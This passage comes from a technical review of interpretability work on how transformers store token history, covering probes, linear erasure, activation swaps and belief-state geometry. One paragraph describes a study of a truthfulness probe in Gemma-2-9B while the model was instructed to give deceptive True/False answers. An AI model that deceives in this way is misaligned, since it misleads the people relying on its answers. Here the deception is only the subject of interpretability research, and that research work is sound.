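| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also worked on large networks that had a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's adjustable scales can imitate separate subspaces. The evidence for onions in the smallest networks is that the alternatives failed there. Linear and MLP probes designed to read all the tokens at once also failed on the 64-number networks, while a probe designed to peel off one token at a time was almost perfect.

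The bracket model has less need for an onion code. Csordás and colleagues point out that a separate direction for every symbol at every position would require about 300 distinguishable directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions. Twenty brackets of a single type need at most 20 directions, and the bracket model has 128 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers can learn onion codes too, but they didn't test any transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists onion codes only for GRUs.

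*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest transformer example. The data had three tokens and a hidden cause with three possible states. In a one-layer transformer, attention gave each token a nearly fixed vector pointing to one corner of a triangle. It weighted a token $n$ places back by about $(1-3p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability that the cause switches to each of the other two states. Adding these weighted vectors produced a fractal, much as the Cantor-style code does.

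With $p = 0.15$, each step back multiplies a token's weight by 0.55. The smaller copies in a triangular fractal of this kind overlap when that factor exceeds one half, so different histories could land close together. The decay rate also reflects how quickly old tokens stop being informative about the hidden cause. The transformer learned this encoding because it helps with prediction, and any record of the history is a side effect. The next step in the network bends the fractal into the belief-state geometry that Shai and colleagues found.

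Other work on transformers favors fixed directions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, that write a token's position into the hidden state. These heads recorded position along a smooth curve in about two dimensions, and the size of their output was only weakly related to position. However, this evidence doesn't show how transformers store the sequence of tokens that filled those positions.

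*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) studies stored sequences more directly. It represents a sequence as a set of element-position pairs, where each element has a vector $f$ and each position has a vector $r$. The encoding sums the products $f r^\top$ over all pairs and applies one linear map to the result. With only two possible elements, as with brackets, this reduces to an additive code with one vector per position.

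They fitted this formula to the hidden states of several kinds of network trained on lists, including transformers. Replacing a network's hidden state with the formula's output hardly changed its behavior. The formula also approximated the hidden states of seven large language models, and it worked for combinations missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

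Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did the same for recurrent networks that copied or reversed six tokens. The networks gave the correct output 99.97% of the time when they used the formula's vectors. For simple sentences in three large language models, the formula explained over 60% of the variance in the hidden states, but left a good deal unexplained.

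These results make it reasonable to guess that the bracket model also uses separate directions. But a network that repeats a whole list has to keep every element in a usable form, while the bracket model was trained only to predict the next token. It could instead store how likely each possible string is.

### Telling the layouts apart

The 35 centres at length 7 would already provide a useful test without any probe. With a separate direction for each bracket, they would span six dimensions, however many numbers the hidden state has. With an unrelated vector for each prefix, they would span 34. The layouts differ in other ways too, assuming little noise:

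| Test | Separate directions | Cantor-style code | Unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared plane with a classifier for each length | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dimensions spanned by the 35 centres | 6 | 1 | 34 |
| Changing one bracket always causes the same shift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear read-out of the third bracket works on withheld prefixes | Yes | No | No |
| That read-out also works at other lengths | Yes | No | No |

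To test for a consistent shift, researchers could compare four prefixes that differ only in their fourth and sixth brackets. In an additive code,

$$c_{((((((( } - c_{((()(((} = c_{((((()(} - c_{((()()(}$$

because both sides contain only the effect of the fourth bracket. Zhang and McCoy ran the equivalent test on their digit sequences. They used three hidden states to predict a fourth, and the correct sequence was the closest match 99.2% of the time.

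The most direct test of consistency across lengths is to train a probe at some lengths and test it at others. For example, one could train a probe to read the third bracket from prefixes of length 3 to 5, then test it at lengths 6 and 7 without further training. Always guessing "open" would be right about 71% of the time, so the probe's accuracy needs to be well above that. A single classifier with one label for each of the 76 prefixes would be a weaker test, because it could memorise a different layout for each length.

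A probe's success can depend on whether it counts brackets from the start or from the end. A model might keep a consistent direction for "two brackets ago" but not for "the third bracket", in which case only a probe that counts from the end would succeed. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes identified black and white pieces with 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

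Neuroscientists use the same approach, called cross-temporal decoding, to study working memory. They train a decoder on brain activity at one moment and test it on activity at all other moments. As *Dynamic layer-specific processing in the prefrontal cortex during working memory* explains, high accuracy across moments indicates a stable code, while accuracy that is high only at the training moment indicates a changing one.

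Memory codes are often partly stable and partly changing. In *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, decoders trained on 40-millisecond windows worked above chance at nearly all other times during the delay, but often less well than in their own window. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* describes a way to reconcile such findings, in which activity changes overall but the memory stays within a "stable subspace" that a fixed read-out can use. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* finds that networks optimised for memory tasks naturally develop a changing code, so a changing code doesn't imply a failing memory. For the bracket model, a grid of training lengths against test lengths would show whether the code is stable, changing or in between.

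Researchers could also fit a separate plane at each length and measure the two principal angles between each pair of planes. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those two within their respective planes. The average squared cosine of these angles is 1 if the planes are identical and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

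Yan and colleagues use this measure elsewhere in the same paper, on a model trained on Markov sequences. They compare the directions that matter for unfamiliar tasks with the subspace for familiar ones, and estimate the chance level of overlap from 2,000 random subspaces. For random planes in 128 dimensions, the overlap averaged about 0.016, and 95% of values lay between about 0.002 and 0.043. From the third layer on, the model's overlap was within that range, so random directions could have produced it too. Better evidence that the model had learned to separate the two is that their overlap was five to nine times the chance level early in training. Yan and colleagues didn't apply the measure to the brackets.

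An overlap far above 0.043 between planes fitted at lengths 6 and 7 would be good evidence of shared directions. A low overlap is harder to interpret, because many different planes can separate the same clusters. Fitting two planes at the same length on different data would show how much agreement to expect. Comparing the full spaces spanned by the centres avoids having to choose a plane, but the overlap expected by chance is much higher. Random subspaces of 19 and 34 dimensions, the most that the centres at lengths 6 and 7 could span, overlap by 0.27 on average.

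Even a clear success across lengths would need care, because a belief over strings can produce its own kind of consistency. Suppose that the hidden state averages one vector for each string that still fits. When all balanced strings are equally likely, 59% of those beginning with `((` continue with an opening bracket. Apart from any trace of the current token, the centres would then satisfy

$$c_{((} = 0.59\,c_{(((} + 0.41\,c_{(()}$$

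and every shorter prefix would similarly lie at a weighted average of its continuations. Any projection preserves these averages, so a plane that separated the prefixes of length 7 would usually separate the shorter ones as well. The shared plane would follow from the way beliefs narrow, even if the vectors for individual strings were completely unrelated. Checking these averages on the real centres would test that explanation directly.

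## Does the model use the history that a probe can read?

A probe's success at reading the bracket history from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses that history. Yan and colleagues trained their probe on the final layer, after which the model only scores each token by comparing the hidden state with a stored vector for that token. Their task has eight tokens, six for the background and two brackets, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the eight scores. Apart from the hidden state's overall scale, at most seven of its 128 directions can therefore affect the prediction, but a probe can read the history from any of the 128. Later positions can't use a final-layer state either, because each layer takes its keys and values from the layer below.

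The history could still matter in earlier layers, where the bracket prefix explains just as much of the variance. Researchers can test this by changing a hidden state partway through the computation and measuring how the predictions change.

### Removing a direction

Suppose that a hidden state $h$ shifts along a direction $u$, a vector of length 1, when the third bracket opens. We can project that direction out:

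$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The new vector has $u \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so a probe that reads $u$ gives the same answer every time. Everything perpendicular to $u$ is unchanged. The remaining layers run on $h'$, and if the predictions get worse, the model was using something in that direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Removing one direction was rarely enough to erase the information, so they trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until probes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Almost any damage to a hidden state can hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT got 94% of words right in an easy version of the task where each word was visible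 in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
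| End of phrase | 22 | 83% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt prediction. Whether the model uses the information also depends on the task. When BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

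The results for grammatical relations are less convincing. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested. They got much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations when they chose the directions using the average hidden state for each label. Removing 41 of these directions reduced accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 94%.

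*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages work well here by proving that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average hidden state. A linear probe's average score for a label equals its score on that label's average hidden state. If these averages are all equal, the scores can differ only through variation within each label, and for the usual losses this variation can't reduce the expected loss. Erasing a property with $k$ labels therefore requires removing at most $k-1$ directions. *LEACE* also gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For 18 parts of speech, this edit removed 17 dimensions, while the repeated-probe method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. The edit did the most damage in layer 11 of BERT's 12, although linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers.

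Linear erasure can miss information that the model uses. If the states for one label form a ball and those for another form a shell around it, the two groups have the same average, but a nonlinear step can still separate them. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so an erasure that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that harms performance.

In the bracket model, researchers would also have to avoid erasing too much. Making the averages equal for all 35 prefixes of length 7 would take up to 34 directions and would erase the open-bracket count along with the order, which would make predictions worse even if the model used only the count. Erasing the latest bracket would also make predictions worse, because later positions compute the count from the individual brackets. The edit should therefore make the averages equal only among prefixes with the same count and the same latest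 bracket. These prefixes form seven groups, so the edit would take at most 28 directions. If it left the loss unchanged, but erasing the count raised the loss, the model would probably not be using the order of the earlier brackets.

### A coin that stops mattering

Small transformers may commonly keep useless history. The 2026 forum post *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* extends the belief-state experiments of Shai and colleagues with a coin whose result matters for a while and then becomes irrelevant. The result remained in the trained transformer's hidden states long after it stopped mattering, although the post's author had expected the model to drop it.

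To test whether the model used this information, the author removed the direction connecting the average hidden states for the two coin results. Removing it after the coin had stopped mattering left predictive accuracy unchanged, but the same kind of removal sharply raised the loss while the coin still mattered. Without that rise, the unchanged accuracy would be weak evidence, because the edit might have missed whatever the model was using.

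The author then tried to make the model forget by giving it narrower hidden states. Narrowing alone didn't work, probably because attention could recover the result from the original tokens. When the author trained models on many coins over six periods, the narrower models dropped the oldest results first. The author concludes that what the models forgot depended on age and not only on usefulness. But the oldest coins had presumably also been useless for the longest time, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate age from usefulness.

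This is a single author's forum post about toy models, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it gives an example of the pattern that a compact sufficient summary would rule out.

### Directions that affect the output

Another way to find the information a model uses is to start from its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to deceive when answering "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked these features by how strongly the probe's weights aligned with them, and separately by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's answer. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

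Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared features and the probe-only features was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. A probe's direction can therefore mix information that the model uses with information that it mostly doesn't use, but this experiment was far from separating the two cleanly.

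Bell tried to separate the directions to which the loss is most sensitive from those that distinguish one prompt from another. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to a hidden state raises the loss fastest. For each model, Bell calculated this gradient for many texts and found the 128 directions that together captured the most of these gradients. In a middle layer, he then either kept only the part of the hidden state in those directions or removed that part, and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the median Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones and is zero when they are the same.

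| Model | Numbers in the hidden state | Keeping only the 128 directions | Removing the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5,120 | 8.85 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In the larger models, removing the supposedly sensitive directions barely changed the predictions, while removing everything else destroyed them. GPT-2 showed the reverse. Bell also swapped each part between 25 pairs of texts in Mistral 7B. When he swapped the 128-direction part, the most likely next token stayed the same 96% of the time. When he swapped the rest, the predictions moved most of the way to the other text's. He concludes that the content Mistral uses for its predictions is in the remaining directions.

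A simpler explanation is that a model may well tolerate losing *any* 3% of its hidden state, which is roughly the share that 128 directions make up in Mistral. Removing 128 random directions would test this, but the comparison across models doesn't include that test. The size of the removed part also affects the reversal. In GPT-2 Small, 128 directions are 17% of the hidden state. When Bell used only 32, or 4%, removing them did less damage (2.28) than keeping only them (5.18), as in the larger models. Size doesn't explain everything, though, since removing 6% of TinyLlama's directions did almost no damage, while removing 8% of GPT-2 XL's did severe damage.

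More seriously, the sensitive directions in the three largest models weren't stable. Bell estimated them from 200 texts and then tested them on 200 others. They captured over 99% of the gradients' squared length in the first set but only 5 to 7% in the second, where random directions would capture about 3%. The directions he removed from these models were therefore only about twice as good as random ones at capturing what the loss is sensitive to in new texts.

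He also measured how much of the distance between the hidden states of different prompts lay within the sensitive directions. Across ten models, this share was close to what a random set of 128 directions would capture, and in TinyLlama the two figures agreed to four decimal places. Information that distinguishes prompts therefore seems no more or less concentrated in the sensitive directions than in others. These experiments give little reason to think that large models store the history in a different part of the hidden state from the information they use.

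### Swapping two bracket histories

Yan and colleagues intervened on the models they trained on simpler data, but for the bracket model they report only probe accuracies and variances. That model needs its own intervention test. Swapping hidden states is probably the best one, because the replacement is a state the model itself produced.

The prefixes `()()()(` and `((()))(` both have seven brackets, leave one unclosed, and end in an opening bracket. An experimenter could put them in two sequences with the same background tokens and bracket positions, so that the sequences differ only in the second and fifth brackets. The experimenter would then copy the hidden state at the seventh bracket of the donor sequence into the same position and layer of the recipient sequence, and run the remaining layers.

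The background tokens should keep their usual probabilities, so the useful measure is $q$, the probability that the next bracket opens, given that the next token is a bracket. If $q_R$ and $q_D$ are the ordinary values for the recipient and the donor, and $q_S$ is the value after the swap, then

$$s = \frac{q_S - q_R}{q_D - q_R}$$

is 0 when the swap has no effect and 1 when the prediction changes completely to the donor's.

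The expected result depends on the unknown size of the training pool. If it contained all 16,796 strings, the correct value of $q$ is 69% for both prefixes, and a swap should change nothing. In a random pool of 64, so few strings begin with each prefix that the correct $q$ is often 0 or 100%. The typical differences below are root mean squares:

| Prefixes to swap | Training pool | Difference in the correct $q$ |
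|---|---|---|
| 7 brackets, both with count 1 | All 16,796 strings | None |
| 7 brackets, both with count 1 | 1,000 random strings | About 13 points |
| 7 brackets, both with count 1 | 64 random strings | About 50 points |
| 7 brackets, counts 1 and 7 | All 16,796 strings | 43 points |
| 18 brackets, both with count 0 | Any | None |

Before swapping hidden states, the experimenter should compare the model's ordinary predictions for prefixes with the same count. If the predictions differ by tens of points, the model has learned which strings are in a small pool, and its predictions depend on the order of the brackets. A swap then shows how much of that dependence goes through the chosen hidden state. A value of $s$ near 1 would mean the model uses the history stored there.

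If the ordinary predictions are nearly equal, the denominator of $s$ is close to zero, so the experimenter should look at the raw change in $q$ instead. If $q$ doesn't change, the model may store the order without using it, or it may ignore that hidden state altogether. Swapping `()()()(` with `(((((((` can distinguish these cases, since both end in an opening bracket but their counts are 1 and 7. If this swap moves $q$ from 69% towards 26% while swaps between equal counts don't change $q$, the model uses the count in that state and not the order. The pairs with 18 brackets provide a check for every pool.

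The experimenter should repeat the swap after each layer except the last. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the swapped state, so the swap always produces the donor's prediction. Measuring predictions at later positions, which can attend to the swapped state, is also useful because two prefixes in a small pool might give the same odds for the next bracket but different odds for the one after it.

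A swap can also change predictions for reasons unrelated to the order. As *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out, an intervention of this kind shows that a hidden state influences the output, but not what information is responsible. To isolate the order, the experimenter could swap only part of the state:

$$h_S = h_R + P(h_D - h_R)$$

Here $h_R$ and $h_D$ are the recipient's and donor's hidden states, and $P$ projects onto the directions (at most 28) that separate prefixes with the same count and latest bracket. The control would replace $P$ with random projections of the same rank. A random 28-dimensional projection captures about 22% of the squared difference between the two states on average, so the control may have some effect too. A second control would use a donor with the same bracket prefix but different background tokens, to measure how much disruption comes merely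 from placing a state in an unfamiliar context.

### Reading the brackets again

A swap may also change nothing because the model recovers the original history from other positions. If the experimenter swaps the state after the second layer, for example, the four layers above can still attend to earlier positions, where the recipient's own brackets remain, and may restore the history before the model makes its prediction. Later positions can also recover it from those brackets without attending to the swapped state.

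Layers can also rebuild missing information without using information from other positions. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's hidden states for all ordinary words at one layer, then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the edit was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was higher up. Since the edit covered all the ordinary words, the later layers probably recovered parts of speech from information that linear erasure had left behind, such as the identity of each word.

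Erasing the property at every layer makes it harder for later layers to rebuild. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. It calculates and applies an edit at the first layer, then calculates the next layer's edit from the states that result, and so on. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses parts of speech, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. In three of the four Pythia models tested, the scrubbed model did worse than guessing tokens by their overall frequency. A model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to predict tokens by frequency, so scrubbing must have disrupted more than its target.

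In the bracket model, an experimenter could erase information about bracket order at every layer and position, using separate edits for each prefix length that preserve the count and the latest bracket. This would test whether the model uses the order anywhere, but not whether it uses the record of the order at one position.

To test a single position, the experimenter could swap its state and then keep the layers above from reading the earlier brackets. They would need to block attention to every position from the second bracket to the one just before the swapped state, not only to the second and fifth brackets, because the hidden states after those brackets may also contain the history. The block would have to cover attention from the swapped position and from all later ones. Removing positions from attention would increase the weight on those that remain, so keeping the attention weights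 and replacing the blocked values with their averages over many sequences would disturb the model less.

The experimenter should first try this blocking without a swap. If the predictions stay accurate, the hidden state at the seventh bracket contains enough for the model to continue, and swaps will show which parts of it matter. If the predictions become inaccurate even though a probe can still read the full prefix from that state, the model normally gets at least some of what it needs by attending to earlier positions. This result would show that the later layers can't simply read the history from the hidden state as a probe does, although the model might still use the stored record when attention works normally.

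## When do hidden states merge different histories?

The bracket model's hidden states separated histories that may have had exactly the same future. On simpler data, transformers often come much closer to keeping only a summary, and their hidden states can be nearly the same after very different inputs.

The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different histories are unlikely to produce exactly the same hidden state, so merging has to be a matter of degree. A model merges two histories if their hidden states are close together compared with the hidden states of histories that a good predictor must tell apart.

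### Three dice

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks besides the bracket task. In the first, each sequence was a series of rolls of one of three biased dice. In the second, each sequence came from one of three first-order Markov chains. In the third, linear regression, each sequence alternated lists of six numbers with a noisy weighted sum of each list, and the model had to infer the weights.

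They grouped the hidden states at the last position by task (which die, for example) and current token. They then measured the residual variance ratio, which is the share of variance that remains within the groups:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mu_{\text{group}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mu\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{group}}$ is the average hidden state of a group and $\mu$ is the overall average. The ratio also compares squared distances, because the average squared distance between two random draws is twice their variance. A ratio of 0.01 means the hidden states of two histories from the same group are typically a tenth as far apart as those of two histories picked at random.

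In the final layer, the ratio was 0.4% for dice and 0.5% for Markov sequences. Two sequences from the same die with the same last roll can differ at almost all of the other 127 positions, yet their hidden states were typically 6% as far apart as those of two random sequences. This is good evidence of merging, because so many rolls can identify the die almost with certainty, and the two histories then give almost the same probabilities for future rolls.

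The unexplained share was larger in earlier layers, up to 2.5% for dice and 7.1% for Markov sequences. For regression, it was 4 to 8% in the layers Yan and colleagues report. Because the regression inputs are continuous, they fitted a straight-line dependence on the current input instead of forming groups. Some of the unexplained share could therefore come from a curved dependence on that input, which has nothing to do with memory.

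Once the die is known, the current roll doesn't help predict the next one, but storing it is still useful because later positions can get information about a roll only by attending to the position where it appeared. Random pairs of histories usually differ in their current roll, so storing it also lowers the ratio. A stricter test would compare only histories that end in the same roll.

While the model still assigns probability to several tasks, its hidden states mix one vector per task, as with the dice. In a middle layer of the Markov model, the weights of these task vectors explained 98% of the variance in the tasks' true probabilities. When Yan and colleagues replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length, the figure fell to 16%.

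They also changed the weights to see whether the predictions would change to match. At every position, they replaced the part of the hidden state in the plane of the task vectors with a randomly chosen mixture and left the rest unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the correct predictions for that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov sequences. In the regression model, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Assigning the weights to the wrong corners of the same plane left the Markov divergence at 0.14 to 0.20.

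The model therefore uses this summary. The rest of each hidden state may still contain a record of earlier tokens, but the later layers didn't use any such record to restore the original mixture.

### More tasks, larger summaries

With three dice, two numbers are enough to give the probability of each die, however long the sequence. If a die could have any bias, a good predictor would need to track how often each face had come up. So histories that should merge when there are only three dice may need to stay separate when any bias is possible.

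Yan and colleagues varied the number of rare tasks in the training data, up to 1,024. The rare tasks together made up 10% of the training sequences, and three common tasks made up the rest. With few rare tasks, the models predicted as if the sequence had to come from a task they had seen in training, but with many, they predicted from the frequencies in the sequence itself. For Markov sequences with eight possible tokens, this change came at about 360 rare tasks for order 1, 70 for order 2 and 10 for order 3.

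The models trained on many tasks stored both kinds of summary. The summary for unfamiliar tasks lay in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. When Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the hidden state's full component along a few of these directions, the models lost 96 to 100% of what they had gained from context on unfamiliar dice and Markov sequences, but only 2 to 4% on the common tasks.

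A hidden state can thus merge two histories along some directions and separate them along others. The dice results also don't show that transformers compress whenever they can, because a model trained on three dice has very little to remember. As with the pool of bracket strings, the training data determine which differences between histories are useful.

### Remembering the last few tokens

In a Markov sequence of order $w$, the next token depends on the last $w$ tokens as well as the task. Yan and colleagues trained models on sequences of order up to 5 with eight possible tokens, and up to 10 with two. The table shows how much variance remained unexplained at the last position in a middle layer, after 30,000 training steps with 64 rare tasks.

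| Possible tokens | Order $w$ | Given task and current token | Given task and last $w$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 66% | 13% |
| 8 | 3 | 79% | 6% |
| 8 | 4 | 78% | 6% |
| 8 | 5 | 77% | 2% |
| 2 | 3 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 5 | 65% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 83% | 16% |
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 8% |

Adding the last $w$ tokens restored most of the fit. Yan and colleagues treat orders 3 and 5 with two tokens as partial exceptions because interactions accounted for about 20% of the explained variance, meaning that the effect of the recent tokens depended on the task. Such interactions concern how the model arranges the information and don't show that it retains anything older. The unexplained variance was nearly as high at order 7, and at order 2 with eight tokens, although the paper gives a range of 2 to 8% for the orders it doesn't treat as exceptions.

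The low ratios at high orders may be misleading. With eight tokens, there are 32,768 possible windows of length 5. Yan and colleagues used 1,024 sequences per task in their main analysis, but they don't say how many they used in this one. If they used the same number here and all windows were equally common, only about 3% of sequences would share their window with another sequence from the same task. Nearly every group would then contain a single hidden state and have no variance, so the ratio would be close to zero even if the window explained nothing.

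Real windows aren't equally common, so the problem would be less extreme, but it could still explain much of the apparent improvement from order 2 to order 5. Estimating the group averages on half the sequences and testing them on the other half would avoid this problem. The drop from 66% to 13% at order 2 is more reliable because there are only 64 windows.

Even at order 1, 16% remained unexplained for this model, compared with 1.2% in the same layer of the model trained on three tasks and six tokens. Part of the difference could come from frequencies that the model tracks for the rare tasks. Training for 100,000 steps lowered the unexplained share, so incomplete learning may also account for some of it.

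### A belief can contain the whole history

The best-known evidence that transformers learn summaries comes from the belief-state experiments of Shai and colleagues. Their main process has a hidden cause with three states, A, B and C. At each step, the cause has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits a letter, which matches its new state 85% of the time.

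If we plot the ideal beliefs for all possible inputs as points in a triangle, they form a fractal. Shai and colleagues' linear map closely reproduced this fractal from a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved along with the model's predictions, so the untrained architecture doesn't explain the result.

Yet this process is a poor test of merging, because two different inputs almost never lead to exactly the same ideal belief. An ideal observer gives state A a probability of 0.9893 after the letters AAAAA and 0.9888 after BAAAA, so the first letter still makes a small difference. A model with perfect beliefs would therefore retain the full input in their least significant digits, much like the number that stores a bracket string as a point in the Cantor set.

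The beliefs recovered from the transformer's hidden states were too imprecise to show whether it retained the first letter. The fitted map had a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical error was around 0.02, forty times the difference between the two beliefs being compared. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain a good approximation of the belief, but not whether they also contain the older letters.

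### What attention can add up

Piotrowski and colleagues explain why a transformer has to build such beliefs indirectly. In an ideal update, the effect of a token depends on the tokens before it. The first A raises the probability of state A from 33% to 85%, while a fifth A in a row raises it by only about 0.01 percentage points. A single attention layer can't easily adjust for this, because it adds up a separate contribution from each position. The best belief it can build this way is

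$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(b_{s \to t} - \pi\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, and $b_{s \to t}$ is the belief about the cause at position $t$ of someone who has seen only token $s$.

These sums needn't be probabilities. For example, the entry for state A after AAAAA in Shai and colleagues' process would be 2.25. In Piotrowski and colleagues' models, hidden states after attention matched the formula closely when the letters were moderately informative, and less closely otherwise. They report that distinct regions stayed well separated when the feed-forward network reshaped this pattern into the ideal one, so this step apparently didn't merge histories either.

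Attention weights also can't be negative. This matters when the cause moves to each of the other states with probability above one third, because an A is then evidence against state A one step later and for it two steps later. A model with one attention head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Adding a second head that wrote in the opposite direction solved the problem.

The additive form suggests that histories merge easily when attention gives every position the same weight. The sum then depends only on how often each token appeared, so all orders of the same dice rolls merge immediately. If the weights fall with distance, the sum keeps some information about the order.

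### A belief that no single layer contains

Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process in which some histories share the same next-token odds but have different futures. The process repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who joins midway has to work out which bits are random. An ideal observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit.

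A linear map couldn't recover these beliefs from any single layer, but it could from all the layers concatenated. The final layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Later positions can still get those distinctions by attending to earlier layers.

Shai and colleagues compared distances between belief states to check that the recovered pattern reflected more than next-token probabilities. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variance in the corresponding distances recovered from the transformer, while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%. The model therefore separated at least some histories that had the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens.

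These distances were measured after the fitted map had discarded everything unrelated to the beliefs. Two inputs with the same belief could look identical after this projection and still be far apart in the full hidden states. The result shows that the model keeps the distinctions it needs, but not that it drops the others.

Training also doesn't have to produce a linear belief state. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights set by hand, that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

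### Sensitivity to a short window

Some transformers seem to rely on recent tokens instead of a belief about the whole past. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on data with a three-token vocabulary and a hidden cause with three states. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens. They compared its output weights with those of the best linear predictor based on the last $n$ tokens, and the match stopped improving at around $n = 6$.

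Their test is good evidence that the model depends on about six tokens, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that attention builds a linearly readable record of the recent tokens. They trained a linear probe to recover the tokens from the hidden state, then applied the predictor's weights to the probe's output. If the hidden state contained only the weighted sum of tokens that the predictor needs, the probe would often get individual tokens wrong, but its errors would cancel in that sum and the final predictions would still be right. The probe's accuracy on each token would be more informative about whether the model stores the tokens separately.

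A list of the last six tokens would not be a full record, because it would merge histories that differ only in older tokens, even though their ideal beliefs differ slightly. It would also not be the smallest summary, because it would separate recent sequences that lead to nearly the same belief.

In the pretrained model Qwen-3-1.7B, Dai and colleagues found that the model didn't necessarily use a belief in the hidden states where a probe could read it. When the cause changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, a probe read the belief well from the first three layers. But replacing the entire hidden state at the last position didn't steer the prediction in those layers, though it did in later ones. The later layers may have recomputed the belief from earlier positions.

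### Tracking the order of shuffled objects

A sequence of shuffles has an especially compact summary, which is the current order of the objects. Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120, however many times they are shuffled. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to give the current order after each of 100 shuffles. This training directly rewarded the models for giving the summary, unlike the next-token training in the other experiments.

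One might expect a model to update the order one shuffle at a time. Instead, some models appeared to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs:

$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4)$$

In this scheme, the hidden state after $l$ rounds contains the combined effect of the last $2^l$ shuffles, so seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles. Consistent with this, the maximum sequence length at which linear probes could identify the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth. Other models first computed whether the total number of pairwise swaps was odd or even, then used a similar scheme for the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

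The middle layers of such a model needn't contain a summary of the whole history. They may merge two histories whose last eight shuffles have the same combined effect, even if the objects are in different orders. A probe for the current order would then fail at those layers, even though they had computed part of what the model needs to find it.

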